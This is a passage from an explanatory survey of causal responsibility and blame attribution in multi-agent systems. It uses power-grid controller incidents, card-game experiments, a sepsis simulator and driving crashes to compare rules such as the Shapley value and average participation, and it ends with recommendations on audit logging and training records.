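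Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility uses such sets. If an agent took $m$ of the actions in a cause, and preventing the outcome requires the investigator to set $k$ actions in total, the agent's degree for that cause is $m/k$. Its overall degree is the highest of these fractions, or 0 if it has no part in any cause.

In incident 1, all three controllers hold back, but two must reroute to clear the overload. Changing one action leaves the loss at 100, so no single action is a but-for cause. Changing any two clears the overload. Changing all three also clears it, but that set is not minimal. In incident 2, A already reroutes, so B or C alone could have prevented the loss by rerouting, and no minimal set includes A.

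| | But-for causes | A's degree | B's degree | C's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident 1 | A and B; A and C; B and C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Incident 2 | B; C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The difference reward was 0 for everyone in incident 1 because it changes only one action at a time. The but-for test on sets avoids this problem because it can change several actions together. The degrees add up to 1.5 in incident 1 and 2 in incident 2, so they cannot be used as shares of the 100 without a further rule.

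B and C receive the same degree in incident 2, although the company had updated only B. The analysis leaves out the update because Triantafyllou and colleagues allow only actions as causes. An investigator could add a variable for which version of B was running. The update would then also be a but-for cause, because the old B would have rerouted on this line. An investigator can find only causes that the model includes, so a model containing only the agents' actions cannot trace an incident to a decision made by the company.

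### When one decision depends on another

In both incidents, each controller acts only once, and all act at the same moment. When agents act over several steps, they react to each other, and the but-for test can give strange results.

Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this with an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water and always does so unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. If an investigator changes only the first action, the assassin poisons the water at the second chance. To save the victim, the investigator has to change the first action and hold the second as it was, so the but-for cause includes the assassin's decision *not* to poison the water the second time. A grid controller that disconnects a line at noon, but would otherwise have disconnected it five minutes later,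 poses the same problem.

The modified definition of Halpern and Pearl handles this case by letting the investigator test some actions while freezing any others at what they actually were. With the second action frozen at "not poison", the first is a cause by itself.

Freezing actions causes a problem in another example, where a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin sees which one the bodyguard chooses and always poisons the other. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The modified definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death because the victim lives if the investigator freezes the assassin's action at "poison the wine" and moves the antidote to the wine. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. The bodyguard could not have saved the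 victim, so Triantafyllou and colleagues think it wrong to count the choice as a cause. The ordinary but-for test gives the answer they want here, that only the assassin's action is a cause.

Their repair starts from a but-for cause, the smallest set of actions whose change prevents the outcome, and splits it according to what each decision-maker knew. An action belongs to the actual cause, $\vec A$, if its decision-maker had the same information in the replay as in the real run. If the information differs, the action belongs to the contingency, $\vec W$, a supporting condition that the investigator must set but does not count as a cause.

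In the water example, the water is clean in the replay, so the assassin makes the second decision in a different situation, and that decision goes into the contingency. In the antidote example, the smallest set no longer includes the bodyguard's action, only the assassin's. In the two grid incidents, no controller's information could change before that controller acted, so the but-for, Halpern-Pearl and repaired definitions all identify the same causes.

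The repair leaves a problem with the degree of responsibility. The assassin in the water example gets 1/2, because $k$ includes the second action. An assassin who would have tried only once gets 1. A more determined killer thus has a lower degree of responsibility. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove the incentive by leaving an agent's own contingency actions out of the count. They also average over all the ways of preventing the outcome instead of taking the highest fraction:

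$$d_i = \frac{\sum_c b_c\, m_c/k_c}{\sum_c b_c}, \qquad k_c = |\vec A_c|+|\vec W_c|-w_c$$

Each $c$ is one cause together with one way of changing it, $w_c$ is the number of agent $i$'s actions in the contingency, and $b_c$ is a weight that the investigator chooses. Both assassins now have a degree of 1. In the grid example, averaging with equal weights lowers each controller's degree in incident 1 from 1/2 to 1/3, and lowers the degrees of B and C in incident 2 from 1 to 1/2 each.

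### How much the definition matters in a card game

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes. Two players followed simple written rules against two opponents who chose partly at random. The researchers examined 250 games that the two players failed to win, with four to eight cards in each hand.

Even in short games, the outcome had many causes. In a five-card game that ended 0–0, the repaired definition gave 19 combinations of a cause and a way of changing it. Which player had the higher degree of responsibility depended on how much of this detail the attribution method used.

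In games with six cards per player, the two players took 12 actions in total. In at least half of these games, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition counted as causes two or more actions that belonged in the contingency, because the player's information would have been different. The but-for test counted three or more such actions as causes. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition also gave at least four causes that were not minimal once contingencies were included, and most of these games had 13 or more causes.

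In the most affected games, correcting these violations changed the two players' degrees by a combined 50% to 112%, depending on the attribution method. These maximums give little indication of the change in a typical game. The Chockler-Halpern degree was the most sensitive to actions in the wrong category, but removing non-minimal causes changed it in only one of the 250 games.

Triantafyllou and colleagues judged the definitions by conditions they had proposed themselves, so someone who thinks the bodyguard helped to cause the death would not accept all of the counted errors as errors. The experiment still shows how much the degrees of responsibility can depend on the definition of a cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues also used players that were simpler than trained agents, and assumed that the investigator knew both the policies and the noise.

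### Effects that pass through someone else

An action can change an outcome directly or by changing what others do next. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a simulator for treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a simulated clinician either accepts it or substitutes another. Suppose a patient dies but survives when the simulation is replayed with a different recommendation. The second recommendation may have been better, or it may have been so poor that the clinician replaced it with a good one.

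To separate these possibilities, the investigator needs three versions of the incident:

1. The real run.
2. A replay with the different recommendation, in which everyone reacts naturally.
3. A replay with the original recommendation, in which the clinician takes the later actions from version 2 and the AI takes those from version 1.

The difference in outcome between versions 3 and 1 is the clinician-specific effect, the part that works through the clinician's behaviour. The same calculation works for any group of agents. In a power grid, it could show how much a change in A's action would have helped by itself and how much by prompting B to reroute.

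Such effects were common in the simulator. The team looked for alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. At one fairly high level of trust, where the clinician seldom overrode the AI, close to 40% of these alternative actions by the AI also had a clinician-specific effect above 75 points. An investigator who saw only the total effect could easily have blamed the AI for choosing a bad treatment, when the outcome would have changed mainly because the clinician responded differently.

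These calculations also need an assumption about noise, so Triantafyllou and colleagues order each variable's possible values and assume that more noise never moves the variable down that order. Any set of transition probabilities can fit this assumption, so data cannot refute it. In a separate test with six agents moving through a network, the team knew the true model and found that using the wrong order made the estimates much less accurate.

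*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides an action's total effect into the part that passes through later decisions and the part that passes through the environment, such as a patient's body. In one simulated case, treatment failed after the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had given drugs to raise blood pressure instead, treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. If only the later decisions of the AI and clinician had changed, and the patient's body had responded as though it had received the original treatment at step 10, the probability would have been 37.4%. The remaining 44.6 points came from the patient's changed condition. Decisions therefore accounted for 45.6% of the total effect and the patient's condition for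 54.4%.

The investigator first lets the decisions change, then lets the patient's condition change as well, so the two parts always add up to the total. They might not if the investigator measured each part starting from the real run, because a later decision may help only a patient whose condition has already improved.

The Shapley value can then divide the part of the effect that passes through decisions between the agents. Across 8,728 alternative actions in the simulator, the separate effects of the AI and clinician, added together, differed from their combined effect by up to 95%, while the Shapley shares always added up to it. The conclusions held when the team repeated the analysis with five other orderings of the variables. In the case above, the clinician might reasonably have foreseen the effect on the patient but not how the AI would react. If so, Triantafyllou and colleagues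 would assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the action. That figure depends on a judgment about foresight as well as on the replays.

The method can also show which moments account for most of the uncertainty. In the same case, knowing the patient's counterfactual condition at step 13 would have removed almost all the uncertainty about the part of the effect that passed through the patient. Most other cases also had only a few such moments. If grid incidents are similar, an investigator could concentrate on reconstructing a few critical minutes.

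### The cost of the search

Finding every cause by trial takes too long in all but small systems. Three controllers that each choose between two actions every five minutes make 36 choices in an hour, which gives almost 69 billion possible sets of changes. Allowing at most four changes per set, as the Goofspiel experiments did, reduces the number to 66,711. This limited search can miss the causes of a failure that would have taken five or more changes to prevent, and it would still be enormous for a substation with 65,000 configurations.

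*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) proposes a quicker method called RA-MCTS. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to spend more time on promising moves. The search changes one agent's action at one time step, then either tests the changes made so far or adds another. Once a set of changes prevents the outcome, the search skips every larger set that contains it, because none of them can be minimal. The search also alternates between agents, looking for causes that would raise each one's degree of responsibility, so that it does not leave any of them out.

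Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested RA-MCTS on three card games, again with at most four changes. With ten cards per player, it always found the exact degrees:

| Game | Most simulated steps RA-MCTS needed | Steps for a full search of one game |
|---|---|---|
| Euchre | 420,000 | up to more than 10 billion |
| Spades | 350,000 | up to more than 6.2 billion |

In 13-card Goofspiel, where calculating the exact degrees of responsibility was not feasible, RA-MCTS reached the known minimum values in 96% of runs. Triantafyllou and Radanovic suggest traffic lights and warehouse robots as applications but did not test the method on either.

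In those tests, the noise was known. When it was not, they drew ten possible sets of noise consistent with the recorded game, ran the search on each and averaged the degrees. The largest error was no more than 0.25 in more than 75% of runs, but an error of that size could still turn a degree of 1/2 into 3/4. A longer search would not remove the error entirely, because many different sets of noise can produce the same recorded game.

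## Dividing responsibility among the agents

A company that wants to charge a loss of 100 to the suppliers of three controllers needs a rule that turns the causal facts into shares of blame. It can't simply use the controllers' degrees of responsibility. Several rules exist, and they give different shares even when each controller makes only one decision.

### What there is to divide

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start from the gap between the best that the agents could have achieved together and what they did achieve:

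$$\Delta = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^b)$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the agents follow the joint policy $\pi$. The joint policy they actually followed is $\pi^b$, and the best one available is $\pi^*$. The calculation excludes harm that no joint policy could have prevented. If the total harm is 100 and a storm would have caused 30 of it whatever the agents did, the agents share responsibility for only the other 70.

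The rules also need to know what each group of agents could have achieved. For a group $S$, $\Delta_S$ is the improvement if its members had switched to their best policies while everyone else carried on as before:

$$\Delta_S = \max_{\pi_S} J(\pi_S,\pi^b_{-S}) - J(\pi^b)$$

In the grid example, these are the improvements:

| Group that changes | Incident 1 | Incident 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0 |
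| B alone | 0 | 100 |
| C alone | 0 | 100 |
| Any two controllers | 100 | 100 |
| All three | 100 | 100 |

Strictly, $\Delta$ is an expected loss, averaged over everything that could happen under the agents' policies. The example involves one decision and no chance, so the expected loss equals the actual one. For a real incident, an investigator would have to calculate each $\Delta_S$ from replays with the same chance events as the incident. Otherwise, the shares would describe the policies in general rather than the incident.

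### What one may ask of a rule

Write $\beta_i$ for the share that a rule gives to agent $i$. Triantafyllou and colleagues list several properties that a good rule might have:

- Validity: the shares never add up to more than $\Delta$.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to exactly $\Delta$.
- Rationality: no group's shares add up to more than $\Delta_S$, the improvement that the group could have made by itself.
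- Symmetry: two agents get equal shares if swapping one for the other makes no difference to what any group could have achieved.
- Invariance: an agent gets 0 if adding it to a group never increases what the group could have achieved.
- Performance monotonicity: if an agent changes its policy while the others keep theirs, and the team does as well as before or better, that agent's share does not go up.

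Some of these requirements conflict, although each sounds reasonable. In incident 1, no controller could have achieved anything alone, so rationality gives each controller a share of 0, but efficiency requires the shares to add up to 100. Giving every agent 0 in every case would satisfy every requirement except efficiency, but an investigator would learn nothing from it.

### Four properties that cannot all hold

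Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. In incident 1, for example, the three controllers are interchangeable, so efficiency and symmetry give each of them 33.3. If C had rerouted while A and B held back, C could not have done more to help, so its share would be 0 under invariance. But the loss would still be 100, so under performance monotonicity C's share would have to stay at 33.3.

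Someone might reply that C does deserve less blame for trying, and that performance monotonicity is at fault for ignoring the attempt. The published proof avoids this objection because its agent really does improve the result. Two agents each choose between doing nothing, taking a half-measure and making a full repair (the labels are added here to the paper's numbered actions). The team's reward is:

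| | Agent 2 does nothing | Agent 2 takes a half-measure | Agent 2 makes a full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 does nothing | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 takes a half-measure | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 makes a full repair | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

If both agents do nothing, the loss is 2. Either could have prevented it alone, so efficiency and symmetry give each agent a share of 1. If agent 1 takes the half-measure instead, the loss falls to 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer change the result, because a half-measure by one agent spoils a full repair by the other. Invariance therefore gives agent 2 a share of 0, and efficiency gives agent 1 the whole 1.1. Agent 1's blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though its action reduced the team's loss.

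The half-measure reduces the loss but also removes agent 2's chance to help, leaving agent 1 as the only agent that could have done better. Jointly trained controllers could easily be in this position, since one controller's switching action can limit what its neighbours can do.

### Five rules and two incidents

Marginal contribution gives each agent the improvement that it could have made alone:

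$$\beta_i = \Delta_i$$

Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as it can without breaking the rationality condition for any group:

$$\max_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \beta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i\in S}\beta_i \le \Delta_S \ \text{ for every group } S$$

The Shapley value has the same formula here as for training credit, with $\Delta_S$ in place of $v(S)$. It is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. Contribution monotonicity means that an agent's share depends only on what it adds to each group and never falls when those additions grow.

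The Banzhaf index also averages what an agent adds to each group, but gives every group equal weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{i\}} \bigl(\Delta_{S\cup\{i\}}-\Delta_S\bigr)$$

Average participation is Triantafyllou and colleagues' own proposal. It takes each group's possible improvement and splits it equally among the group's pivotal members, meaning those that add something to at least one group:

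$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^n-1}\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{c_i}{1+\sum_{j\in S}c_j}\,\Delta_{S\cup\{i\}}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ is pivotal and 0 if it is not.

In incident 1, the Banzhaf index for A is the average of what A adds to the four groups it could join: no one, B, C, and B with C. A adds 100 to B, 100 to C and nothing to the other two, so its share is 200/4, or 50. Under average participation, A gets half of the 100 it could have saved with B, half of the 100 with C, and a third of the 100 with both. These add up to 133.3, and dividing by the seven possible groups gives A a share of 19.0.

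| Rule | Incident 1: A, B, C | Total | Incident 2: A, B, C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 100, 100 | 200 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 for A; B and C split 100 in any proportion | 100 |
| Shapley value | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 100 | 0, 50, 50 | 100 |
| Banzhaf index | 50, 50, 50 | 150 | 0, 50, 50 | 100 |
| Average participation | 19.0, 19.0, 19.0 | 57.1 | 0, 42.9, 42.9 | 85.7 |

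In incident 1, the Banzhaf index hands out 150 for a loss of 100. Marginal contribution does worse in incident 2, where it charges the whole loss twice, having charged nobody in incident 1. The properties explain these results:

| Rule | Validity | Efficiency | Rationality | Symmetry | Invariance | Performance monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
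| Max-efficient rationality | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shapley value | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Banzhaf index | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Average participation | yes | weaker form | no | yes | yes | weaker form |

The total responsibility that average participation assigns equals the average of $\Delta_S$ over all groups, which is the weaker form of efficiency. The method's weaker form of performance monotonicity applies only when an agent's change of policy leaves the same agents pivotal. It would not apply to C's rerouting in incident 1, because C would stop being pivotal.

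### How the policies came about

In incident 2, the Shapley value gives B and C 50 each, although the company had changed only B, and C did what it had always done on that line. The rule cannot distinguish them because its only inputs are the current policies and their results. If the company had updated C instead and left B with an old habit of holding back, the shares would be the same.

An investigator can bring the history back in by changing the comparison. All five rules above compare the agents with the best they could have done. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining collective behaviour, also uses the Shapley value, but it compares the agents' learned policies with a baseline policy. For each group, it calculates the outcome when members of the group follow their learned policies and everyone else follows the baseline. Applied to the extra loss in incident 2, this gives very different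 shares for different baselines:

| Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every controller reroutes | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Every controller holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The policies from before the update | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Under the old policies, A and B rerouted and the overload cleared, so the new B accounts for the entire loss. This comparison seems right for measuring the loss the update caused, but it would be a poor way to judge how fragile the grid was, since it assigns C no share even though C had never learned to help. Whoever chooses the baseline should therefore state it along with the shares.

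### Two simulated tests

Triantafyllou and colleagues checked performance monotonicity in a simulated world of 64 cells. One agent steers a vehicle towards a goal and sometimes plans with the wrong penalties for dangerous cells. Another agent can override it, with a small penalty each time. They trained the overriding agent against a model of its partner and varied the model's accuracy. The overriding agent does best when the model is correct, so a rule that assigns less blame for better performance should blame it least in that case.

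Marginal contribution, max-efficient rationality and average participation never gave the overriding agent less blame for an incorrect model than for the correct one. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical when there are only two agents, did give it less blame for some incorrect model. A developer whose pay depended on a low Shapley share would therefore have a reason to train the agent with the wrong partner. The fault in incident 2 arose from training with the wrong partners.

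The other test has four agents that move through a graph and choose between an upper and a lower level at each step. The team earns 1 if enough agents choose the lower level and loses 1 otherwise. All four always choose the upper level, and the researchers vary how many must switch for the team to earn 1, from one to four. The agents' choices also have different weights, so when two agents are needed, only one pair has enough combined weight.

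When any one agent could fix the problem, marginal contribution assigned the full loss to each of the four agents. When two had to change, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality both fell to zero, and the Banzhaf index assigned a total greater than the loss. The Shapley value always assigned a total equal to the loss. Under the formula for average participation, the total is 100% of the loss when one agent is enough, but only 33%, 13% and 7% when two, three and four are needed. It therefore assigns the least responsibility for failures of coordination, which joint training is most likely to produce.

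Both tests use simple policies written or computed for the purpose, in worlds small enough to solve exactly. They confirm the theory's predictions about the rules. How often a Shapley share would reward worse behaviour in a realistic grid is still unknown.

### When the policies are only estimated

An investigator may have to estimate the agents' policies from records of what they did. A company that has kept each controller's network should have less difficulty, since it can run the network again. However, a supplier may refuse to hand over its network.

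The easiest approach is to make one best guess of the policies and apply the rule to it. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' tests, such point estimates typically gave an agent too much blame under the Shapley value, and the error grew with the uncertainty. They therefore propose another property, Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people go than to make one innocent person suffer. Uncertainty about the policies must never raise an agent's share above what it would be if the policies were known. To guarantee this, the investigator calculates each agent's share under every plausible joint policy and keeps the lowest:

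$$\hat\beta_i = \min_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}} \beta_i(\pi)$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the set of joint policies that fit the evidence. The guarantee holds only if the real policies are in it.

The records for the two agents in the proof might show that agent 2 did nothing but not whether agent 1 did nothing or took the half-measure. The Shapley shares are 1 and 1 if agent 1 did nothing, and 1.1 and 0 if it took the half-measure. If the investigator wrongly guesses that agent 1 did nothing, agent 2 receives 1 when it should receive 0. The investigator could instead assume the plausible policies with the best result, which ensures that the total is never too high. Here that means assuming the half-measure, so agent 1 receives 1.1 even if it did nothing and should have received 1. With the Blackstone-consistent shares of 1 and 0, neither agent can receive too much, but if both did nothing, half of the loss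 of 2 goes unassigned.

In both simulated worlds, the Blackstone-consistent Shapley value never assigned any agent too much blame, and it assigned less in total as uncertainty grew. The method is slower than a point estimate, taking about 92 seconds rather than 2 on a laptop in the four-agent world. The cautious version of average participation stayed closer to its own exact shares than the other rules did to theirs, while the Shapley version assigned more blame. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when uncertainty was fairly small.

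Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that too little blame also does harm, because it weakens the incentive to behave well. If suppliers control the records, a supplier that keeps poor ones widens the set of plausible policies, which can lower its agent's share of the blame but never raise it. A company that adopts the cautious rule would therefore need a separate penalty for missing records.

### Blaming a group that could have coordinated

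*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen whose situation resembles that of the controllers in incident 1. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish in their lake will die. Each correctly believes that at least ten others will overfish, so each overfishes too. No fisherman could have expected to change the outcome alone, so a definition of blame based on individuals assigns each one almost none, although the group clearly ruined the lake.

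Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the group and ask what it would have cost the members to coordinate. If they shared no language, the cost may have been prohibitive and the group deserves little blame. If they could easily have agreed on fines or sensors, it deserves a lot. For a group that could have replaced situation 1 with situation 2, its blameworthiness for outcome $\varphi$ is

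$$\max\bigl(0,\ \Pr_1(\varphi)-\Pr_2(\varphi)\bigr)\times\frac{N-\max(c_2-c_1,\,0)}{N}$$

$\Pr_1$ and $\Pr_2$ are the probabilities of the outcome in the two situations, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the group's costs. $N$ sets how much weight costs get. If coordination would have cut the probability of a blackout from 100% to 10% at an extra cost of 20, with $N$ at 100, the group's blameworthiness is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If the group had several ways to coordinate, its blameworthiness is the highest figure that any of them gives.

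The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate this with a seven-person committee in which a bill needs four votes to pass and five members vote no. One of the five believed that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes, that members could raise these chances by applying social pressure, and that changing her vote would cost her 2,000. Her blameworthiness is 0.073, out of 0.390 for the whole group. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her blameworthiness would be 0.120. If she had believed that pressure was less effective, the group's blameworthiness would fall to 0.317, but hers would rise slightly to 0.079 because her vote would matter more. Even a member who voted yes has a blameworthiness of 0.022, since she could have put pressure on the others.

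These figures depend on beliefs and costs, which someone has to supply. Friedenberg and Halpern let an investigator use the beliefs a person ought to have had, so a drunk driver who felt safe can still be blamed. This would also help with controllers, whose networks contain no stated beliefs. Friedenberg and Halpern's definition covers only cases in which each agent acts once.

In incident 1, the three controllers acted at the same moment without communicating. If they had no way to coordinate, this definition gives the group a blameworthiness of 0. The company could have made coordination possible by retraining at least two of them together or giving them a channel for messages. If the group included the company's engineers, the calculation would include those options and their costs, and most of the blame would probably fall on people.

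Some philosophers doubt that a group's blame can always be divided among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss a 1968 argument by D. E. Cooper, who compared a group to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, not from a measurable amount of each. Cooper would presumably reject efficiency, the requirement that the members' shares add up to the group's total blame. Joint training strengthens his objection, because controller A's behaviour depends partly on what B and C did during training. A company may still have to divide a bill, but it could do so without claiming that the shares measure a property the controllers already had.

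### Agents with different abilities

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* applies the Shapley value to cases in which chance affects what agents can do. In its main example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. Car 1 has a 20% chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and car 2 has a 60% chance if it does. They crash unless at least one stops. Neither brakes, so a crash is certain.

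Even if both had braked, they would have crashed 12% of the time. The paper subtracts this unavoidable risk and calls the remaining 0.88 the attributable value. To divide it, the calculation holds some cars to what they did and assumes that the others do their best to prevent a crash:

| Cars held to not braking | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Car 1 | 0.60 |
| Car 2 | 0.20 |
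| Both | 1.00 |

Car 1's share is the average of what it adds when considered first and when considered second:

$$\tfrac12(0.60-0.12)+\tfrac12(1.00-0.20)=0.64$$

Car 2's share is 0.24. Car 1 gets more because its brakes were more likely to work, so its failure to use them mattered more. This makes sense if both cars came with those brakes. But if car 2's brakes were poor because its owner had neglected them, the neglect halved car 2's share and raised car 1's, since each share would have been 0.48 had car 2's brakes been as good as car 1's. As with the update to B, the rule doesn't account for how the agents came to be the way they are.

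The paper also proposes that each agent choose its actions to maximise its reward minus a penalty proportional to its share of responsibility. It shows how to compute strategies where no agent would gain by changing only its own. The proposal is still theoretical, and the paper leaves learning agents to future work. Joint training with this penalty would probably run into the problem from the impossibility proof, because a Shapley-based penalty can rise when an agent makes a crash less likely.

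### Three crashes in a driving simulator

In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored three types of crash from the records of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. They recreated each one in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and converted the last ten seconds into moves on a grid of 8 to 12 cells.

For each time step and each group of vehicles, the method starts from the recorded positions and calculates the probability of a crash if the group takes the safest actions available at that step while the other vehicles repeat what they did. From the next step on, every vehicle is assumed to drive as safely as possible. The method adds up each group's crash probabilities over all the steps, applies the Shapley value and scales the results to sum to 1. Because of this scaling, the scores are shares of blame, although Niu and colleagues call each one a degree of responsibility.

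| Crash | Scores |
|---|---|
| Two cars drive side by side and one hits a standing pedestrian | 1 for the car that hit the pedestrian, 0 for the other |
| A car making a U-turn collides with an oncoming motorcycle while another vehicle passes | 0.5 for the car, 0.5 for the motorcycle, 0 for the other vehicle |
| A car leaving a petrol station merges into the path of a truck | 1 for the car, 0 for the truck |

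The car and the motorcycle share the blame equally because either could have prevented the crash by stopping, just as either B or C could have prevented the loss in incident 2. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out the law and the conventions of the road, so one vehicle's U-turn does not affect the scores. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a more extreme case. One driver runs a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by acting differently, while a second driver, who obeyed every traffic rule, would probably have avoided it by speeding. A method based only on outcomes assigns more blame to the second driver.

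Only one step can affect the method's scores, the one at which the crash became unavoidable, because Niu and colleagues also assumed that every move succeeds. Safe driving from any earlier point would still have prevented the crash, and nothing could have prevented it afterward. The method therefore assigns a vehicle no responsibility for creating the danger earlier if others still had time to respond.

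Computing time could be an obstacle for larger systems. The two-vehicle crashes took 3 seconds or less to score, but the three-vehicle crash took 88 seconds. To save time, Niu and colleagues suggest first discarding every agent that could not have reduced the risk by changing a single action while the other agents' actions stayed the same. This shortcut would fail in incident 1, where it would discard all three controllers. Niu and colleagues also say that the method doesn't yet handle pile-ups, in which one crash leads to others.

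### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Engineers making repairs probably need the table of group improvements more than any set of shares. Marginal contribution is the table's simplest summary. In incident 2, it shows that correcting either B or C would be enough. In incident 1, a marginal contribution of zero doesn't mean a controller is blameless, but it does mean that retraining that controller alone won't help. The table's rows for pairs show which controllers to retrain together. In a large warehouse, dividing blame among events may be more useful than dividing it among robots. *Blame Attribution for Multi-Agent Pathfinding Execution Failures* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2023) does this for faults that occur while many agents follow planned routes, using the Shapley value and a faster approximation of it.

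Performance monotonicity is the most important property for incentives. A deployed controller responds to blame only if its training uses the shares, but its developers respond either way. Marginal contribution never penalises an improvement, though it can count the same loss several times. Average participation never assigns more blame in total than the loss, and is a reasonable compromise if coordination is not the main problem. If coordination is the main problem, both rules may assign so little blame that developers have hardly any reason to fix it, and the company might do better to reward them for the team's result.

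Compensation payments have to add up to the loss, which favours the Shapley value. Friedenberg and Halpern cite work by Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to court cases in which one party's harm depended on what earlier parties had done, and found that the results seemed to fit some past decisions. But courts have their own rules for apportioning damages, and companies can agree on others by contract. In incident 2, the supplier of C could fairly object to paying 50, because the controller behaved just as it had when the company accepted it. To account for that objection, the parties would have to agree on a baseline before anything went wrong.

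## Keeping records and naming the cause after a failure

Companies that have agreed on a baseline still need records to apply it. In incident 2, the final switch positions show that A rerouted and that B and C held back. They don't show what B observed, which version of B was running, or whether C had ever learned to help. Nobody can collect most of this information after the loss, so the company has to decide beforehand what to keep.

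### What to record while the agents are working

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework for the Australian government, recommends logging each agent's actions, messages, state changes, intermediate outputs and relevant context, and giving each running copy of an agent a separate identity. Separate identities are especially important when agents share weights, because investigators can't tell B from A if a log entry names only the shared network. The framework covers agents built on language models, but someone investigating a grid failure would need much the same information.

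*AUDITA* relies on three further items that standard logs leave out: the earlier messages an agent was responding to, the effect its message should have, and the exact model version and random seed. A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, so the same program with the same seed makes the same choices.

For incident 2, a useful record would include:

| Record | What an investigator could learn |
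|---|---|
| Each agent's observations, as it received them | Whether B and C could see the overload, and whether C could see A rerouting |
| Whatever each agent retained from earlier steps | Whether an earlier event affected B's choice |
| Actions, and the probabilities the policy gave to the alternatives | Whether holding back was B's usual choice or a rare random one |
| Messages, with their author, order and time of arrival | Whether anyone warned B or C in time |
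| Switch positions and line loads after each action | Whether A's rerouting actually took effect |
| Model version, software version and random seed | Whether the new B was running, and how to reproduce its choice |

The record needs to include the agents' observations even if it also includes the true line loads, because a sensor may have been late or wrong. If B's input showed a normal load, the fault may lie in the sensor rather than in B's policy.

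If three suppliers provide the controllers, an investigator may be unable to combine their separate logs. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared system of identities and a shared log that reveals tampering, with each organisation signing the record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the supplier to its account but doesn't prove that the action happened. The EU's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to record events, but *AUDITA* points out that debugging logs don't establish who wrote each entry, what order the entries were written in, or whether any are missing.

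Signed records can be small. In *AUDITA*'s simulated facility, each signed message added 393 bytes, and the record of a complete incident took 118 kilobytes. A grid controller's observations would probably take more space.

### Training history as evidence

Even a perfect log from the day of incident 2 would show only that B held back, not how it came to do so. The fault arose earlier, when the company retrained B alongside stand-in programs that always rerouted. To discover this, an investigator would need the training history:

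- which agents trained together, with the exact version of each partner or the code of any stand-in
- the reward formula, including the size of each penalty, and the method of credit assignment
- the simulator version, the situations it covered and the random seeds
- a saved copy of each agent's weights before and after every update
- the tests that each new version passed, and the partners that took part in them
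- the date of each update and the name of the person who approved it

The investigator could then test whether the update was a cause. The investigator first gives the old B the observations recorded in incident 2. If it reroutes, the investigator replays the incident with the old B and the real A and C to see whether the overload clears. This requires the old B's weights, as does any blame rule that uses the pre-update policies as its baseline. The supplier of C would likewise need a copy of the version that the company accepted, to show that C had not changed.

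To test whether the stand-ins caused B's bad habit, the investigator could retrain the old B several times with the stand-ins and several times with the real partners, using different random seeds. If eight of ten copies trained with the stand-ins hold back, compared with one of ten trained with the real partners, then the stand-ins made the fault much more likely, although B might still have developed it without them. A single retraining of each kind could mislead, because the result may depend on luck.

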